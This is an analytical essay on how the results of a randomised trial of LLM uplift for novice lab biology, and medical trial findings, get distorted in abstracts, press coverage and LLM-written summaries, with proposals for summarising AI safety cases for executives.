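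The phrase "1.4 times uplift" leaves out the interval, which includes the possibility that LLMs make novices less successful. It also leaves out that the researchers chose this analysis afterwards, and that the estimate is for one typical task, not for making a virus. A reader who assumed the same gain on each of the three core tasks might calculate 1.42³, or about 2.9. The statistical model's estimate for completing all three is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that would give about 8.7%, or two more successes per 100 novices.

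The LLM group did slightly worse on the core tasks, but the statistical model's estimate for them is above 1 because it also uses results from the individual tasks, and the LLM group did better on four of those five. Combining the results this way makes sense if LLMs help about equally with every task, but the participants' transcripts give some reason to doubt that. The LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

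The two statements are compatible because the data are consistent with both no effect and a moderate benefit, though the data make a very large benefit unlikely.

### From the paper to the press

The nonprofit that ran the trial announced it in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Later coverage included Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* and, on a technology news site, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The paper and the coverage contain examples of five common changes:

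| Change | Fuller version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| A range becomes a point | Results section: 0.79 times the success rate, interval 0.24 to 2.62 | Abstract: 5.2% against 6.6%, with no interval |
| "Not shown" becomes "shown not" | Results section: no significant difference in completion | Discussion: LLMs "did not improve completion" |
| A past result becomes a general claim | The LLM group got further through the steps | Section heading: LLM access "accelerates progress through experimental protocols" |
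| A condition disappears | People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells | Hindustan Times: they performed no better |
| A comparison disappears | 69% succeeded at growing cells with LLMs, 55% without | Quantum Zeitgeist's headline: 69% |

Three of the five changes happened inside the paper. The discussion adds, in the same sentence, that the low completion rates limit what the result can show, but anyone who quotes only the first half of the sentence omits this caveat. In the results section, Hong and colleagues also describe the model's interval as "likely ruling out" effects above 2.62 times, but in the discussion they describe it as "excluding" them.

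The trial's abstract concludes that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion. It doesn't mention that the trial's statistical power was so low that it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. It also leaves out the paper's warning that the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Nor does it mention that the safety classifiers were off, so a reader might credit them with keeping the success rate low.

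Active Site's announcement explains the role of chance better than the abstract does, because it says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. But it gives a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times right after the two completion rates, without mentioning a model. That range matches the Bayesian model's interval for the core tasks, which is much narrower than the interval from the completion rates alone.

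The announcement also reports that the LLM group did better at 16 of 17 steps (the paper counts 21 of 22). Either count seems like stronger evidence than it is, because a person who gets stuck at one step also fails all the later ones.

In a post for METR (2026), a co-author describes the main outcome as "end-to-end success" across the core tasks. According to the paper, however, participants did not combine the tasks into an end-to-end workflow. For the virus task, for example, staff supplied the DNA. The co-author is more careful about what the trial means for risk, reporting that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat and warning that such trials might underestimate what people could do with AI outside a study.

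Hindustan Times gives the raw counts, four people against five, which show how little data there is. It does not mention the intervals, the 1.42 estimate or the missing classifiers. It also calls the study the first randomised trial of its kind in a laboratory, but Hong and colleagues claim only that it is the largest public one, and they cite earlier pilot studies.

The original analysis had left out some information before anyone wrote the abstract. In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined how the LLM group had done at assembling DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used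 the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and bad advice from the LLMs may explain some of the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A summary that leaves out "mid-2025" therefore turns a result about old models into a claim about current ones.

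Leaving out the setting can make two studies seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that LLMs gave novices substantial uplift on problems they solved on a computer. Hong and colleagues' participants had to make things work in a laboratory. If summaries shorten these results to "AI helps novices with biology" and "AI doesn't help novices with biology", readers may waste time arguing about which study is right.

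### Slanted abstracts in medicine

Medical researchers call it "spin" when a report makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested how spin affects readers. They took published abstracts with slanted conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome, and rewrote them without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. Theirs was the earliest randomised trial of spin's effect on readers that a 2017 review identified.

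The 150 clinicians who read the slanted version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This effect is small and could be close to zero, but it is still worrying because the readers were clinical researchers and grant reviewers, who should be harder to mislead than most people. They also rated the slanted trials as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so some might have corrected their first impression by reading it.

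Copying and shortening have also introduced errors into accounts of this study. A university repository's copy of the abstract gives the interval for the difference in rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so conflicts with the reported significance. The estimate of −0.59 is midway between −1.13 and −0.05, so somebody probably dropped a minus sign. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reported that the researchers had rewritten abstracts to add spin, when they had removed it, so its readers wouldn't learn that journals had published the slanted versions.

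Readers who go back to the full article may still find spin there. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. It found spin in at least one section of 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Main texts have more sections in which spin can appear, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean they are worse.

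Medical researchers usually want to show that a treatment works, so a slanted abstract typically plays down a disappointing main result and emphasises a better secondary one. AI developers usually want to show that their model *doesn't* help attackers, so a non-significant result suits them, and it is tempting to present "no significant difference" as "no difference". *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a study of blood cancer research, lists "unsupported claims of equivalence" as a type of spin. Reviewers of system cards should look for this type in particular.

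### Summaries by language models

People increasingly ask chatbots to shorten long documents. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about a whole group, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

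One abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion. A model that summarized a system card this way might turn "solved none of 20 intrusion tasks with standard tools" into "cannot break into networks".

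LLaMA had one of the worst results. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of these three kinds, as did 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain such claims, but 89 is less than five times 20. The 39 is an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow very quickly as the chance of it happening approaches 100%. The paper's headline finding, that LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than expert-written ones to contain broad generalisations, also presents an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of chances. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained them, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the LLM summaries did, or a little over twice as many.

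"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" recommends Anthropic's Claude because its summaries "did not significantly differ" from the originals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this treats the failure to show a difference as evidence that there was none. Broad claims appeared in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as in the originals. They appeared in 41 of the summaries by OpenAI's ChatGPT-4.5, and that result counted as significant. The recommendation is much better supported for the older Claude 2, which made broad claims in 19.

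Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies backfired, nearly doubling the odds that a summary would make a broad claim. For DeepSeek, the number of summaries with such claims rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24. Setting the models to produce less random text made such claims less common.

Some of the changes the researchers counted are not serious errors. For example, turning "coffee did not cause" into "coffee does not cause" is often harmless. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. The expert summaries came from one medical publication written for doctors, so other human writers might do worse.

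Tests of somewhat newer models suggest the problem persists. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trials, and scored the summaries from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.73 for handling statistics but only 1.55 for avoiding claims that weren't in the source. Readers who checked only the numbers would miss most of the errors. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific claims more highly than both laypeople and experts did, which may be one reason they write so many. It advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 for science summaries.

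None of these studies used AI safety documents. A 186-page risk report could be harder to summarise than a medical abstract, because a condition on page 12 may limit a conclusion on page 150. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows a slow but dependable way to check a summary. The researchers had five models write abstracts of their unpublished paper, compared every claim with the full text, and listed the errors.

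### Summaries for executives

Barrett and colleagues propose several ways to summarise a safety case for executives and regulators. Their main proposal is a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence and the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the quantified confidence in the main claim. They favour visuals over text in their executive summary, but in the full section they recommend combining pictures, words and numbers.

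The diagram would at least stop a developer from using impressive tests to hide a weak argument. In the paper's example, quantified confidence is low, which the paper suggests might well happen in a realistic cyber case. It predicts that executives would ask why, but they couldn't tell from the diagram, because a long list of stated assumptions lowers the figure just as poor monitoring does.

A single rating can also hide the most important weakness. Hong and colleagues' trial was randomised and blinded, so it might receive a high rating for evidence quality. But it had too few successes to detect a moderate effect, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. "Agreement" is also ambiguous, since METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research but not the conclusion. The ratings would be more useful if a sentence under each one gave the main reason for it.

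In the second proposal, from Bloomfield and Rushby, an evaluator writes a "sentencing statement" that begins with a judgement, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The evaluator then explains why it is sound, confirms that the evidence is sufficient, describes the search for doubts, and identifies what evidence could disprove the judgement.

This makes a particular person responsible for the conclusion, and the last item gives later readers something to watch for. But the example has no place for a level of confidence, and writing the statement could become a formality. The firm that supported the Nimrod's safety case without properly checking it might have been just as willing to write "I have actively explored doubts". A statement such as "I spent nine days looking for doubts, found 14, and couldn't resolve two" is harder to write without having done the work.

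Barrett and colleagues also suggest a "safety-case on a page" for some readers. They say it must stay true to the full argument while emphasising what matters most to the reader, but they don't say what to cut. Authors will be tempted to cut the side-claims, because they are neither results nor conclusions. A one-page version of the seven-day shutdown argument, for example, might list the three deadlines but omit the side-claim that there are no delays between the activities. A safer rule is to keep every side-claim that could overturn the conclusion if it were false, and to say which one the authors trust least.

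One piece of advice on wording is to frame risks negatively. Patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. By the same reasoning, a developer should report that its filter let through three of 100 harmful requests rather than that it blocked 97.

Negative framing counteracts a developer's wish to sound reassuring, but it also biases the reader. Giving both numbers is fairer and takes only a few more words: "Of 100 harmful requests, the filter blocked 97 and let three through." Writers also need to identify which outcome is bad. In the biology trial, it is worrying that four of 77 novices with LLMs succeeded, and "73 of 77 failed" is the reassuring version.

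When a risk could cause varying amounts of damage, Barrett and colleagues favour a curve that shows how likely each amount is. They admit that their own analysis couldn't produce one for the cyber case.

They say that developers should test such summaries in randomised trials with the intended readers, and that the designers of a summary shouldn't take part in the feedback rounds. They didn't run such a trial, so nobody knows whether their diagram helps executives make better decisions. Boutron and colleagues' method would suit such a trial well. Researchers could randomly assign each executive one of two summaries of the same safety case, then ask which evidence the conclusion depends on and how sure the authors are.

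### A short summary that keeps its conditions

The biology trial fits into one paragraph without losing the facts that a decision-maker needs:

> In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks on separate laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters. Four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped. People with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people without it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial did not test newer models, trained biologists or a complete project.

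This leaves out the faster progress at growing cells, the transcripts and the details of the model, but none of these should change how a board reads the main result. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "A mid-2025 trial with 153 novices was too small to show whether AI helps beginners make a virus, and its results are compatible with anything from a large decrease in success to a 2.6-fold increase."
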